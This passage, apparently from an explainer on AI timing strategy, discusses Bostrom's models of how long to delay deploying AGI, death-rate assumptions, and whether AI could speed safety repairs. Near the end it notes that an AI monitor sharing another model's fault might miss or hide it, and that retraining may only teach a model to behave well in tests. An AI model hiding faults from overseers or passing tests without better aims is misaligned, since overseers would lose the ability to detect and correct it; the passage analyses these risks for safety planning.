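In the middle column, the best wait is short if safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also if it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

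The assumed death rate is too high for the next few years. A 2.5% yearly chance of dying gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. With that lower rate, the 3.2-year wait in the table becomes 8.6 years. This weakens the case for hurrying, but is consistent with Bostrom's general finding that the best delays are usually under ten years.

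People who care less about the distant future should wait longer in the basic model, because they give less weight to the extra centuries. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. The model counts only extinction as failure, so someone who would hate living under an AI's control should accept less risk than the calculation implies.

The most important assumption in Bostrom's 2026 paper is that only people alive today count. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely. In an online preface to the 2026 paper, he says finding the best date overall would require considering factors the paper leaves out.

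In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is best to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists but before it is widely used. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months, when researchers can study the real system, then slow as they use up the easy improvements. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also base the launch date partly on test results, waiting longer if the system keeps failing.

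This supports a wait like Amodei's more than an immediate pause. But Bostrom's models assume that someone can hold the system back for the full calculated delay, and a company with a lead of a few months could not do that alone. Hurrying to AGI would also leave governments less time to agree on a joint pause.

### Whether AI could speed up the repair

Bostrom expects rapid safety progress after AGI arrives partly because AI could do some of the work. How much this would help depends on which part of the response is slow. Suppose the six months of repair in the example consist of two months to reach an agreement and four months of technical work. If AI did the technical work four times as fast, it would take one month, and people would finish just in time instead of three months late. Even if the technical work took no time, they would have only one month to spare, because recognising the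 problem and agreeing on a response would still take five.

AI could also help people notice problems by reading far more records of other AIs' behaviour than human monitors could. But an AI with the same fault might miss it or hide it, so AI is most useful for repairs that people can check easily. For example, engineers can test whether a security patch works, but it is much harder to tell whether retraining has given a model better aims or only taught it to behave well in tests.

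The time available to fix a mistake also depends on what companies use a new model for first. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company can use a new model for safety work first. If it used the model for both from the first day, it would fix the mistake faster but also reach the point of no return sooner.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every problem to a future superintelligence, because some problems will arise before a trustworthy one exists and others can be solved only in advance. For example, the winner of a race would have little reason to sign a power-sharing agreement after winning. The paper recommends building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI. If governments in the example had agreed beforehand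 on what to do, and AI still did the technical work in one month, people would have two months to spare even if AI progressed twice as fast.
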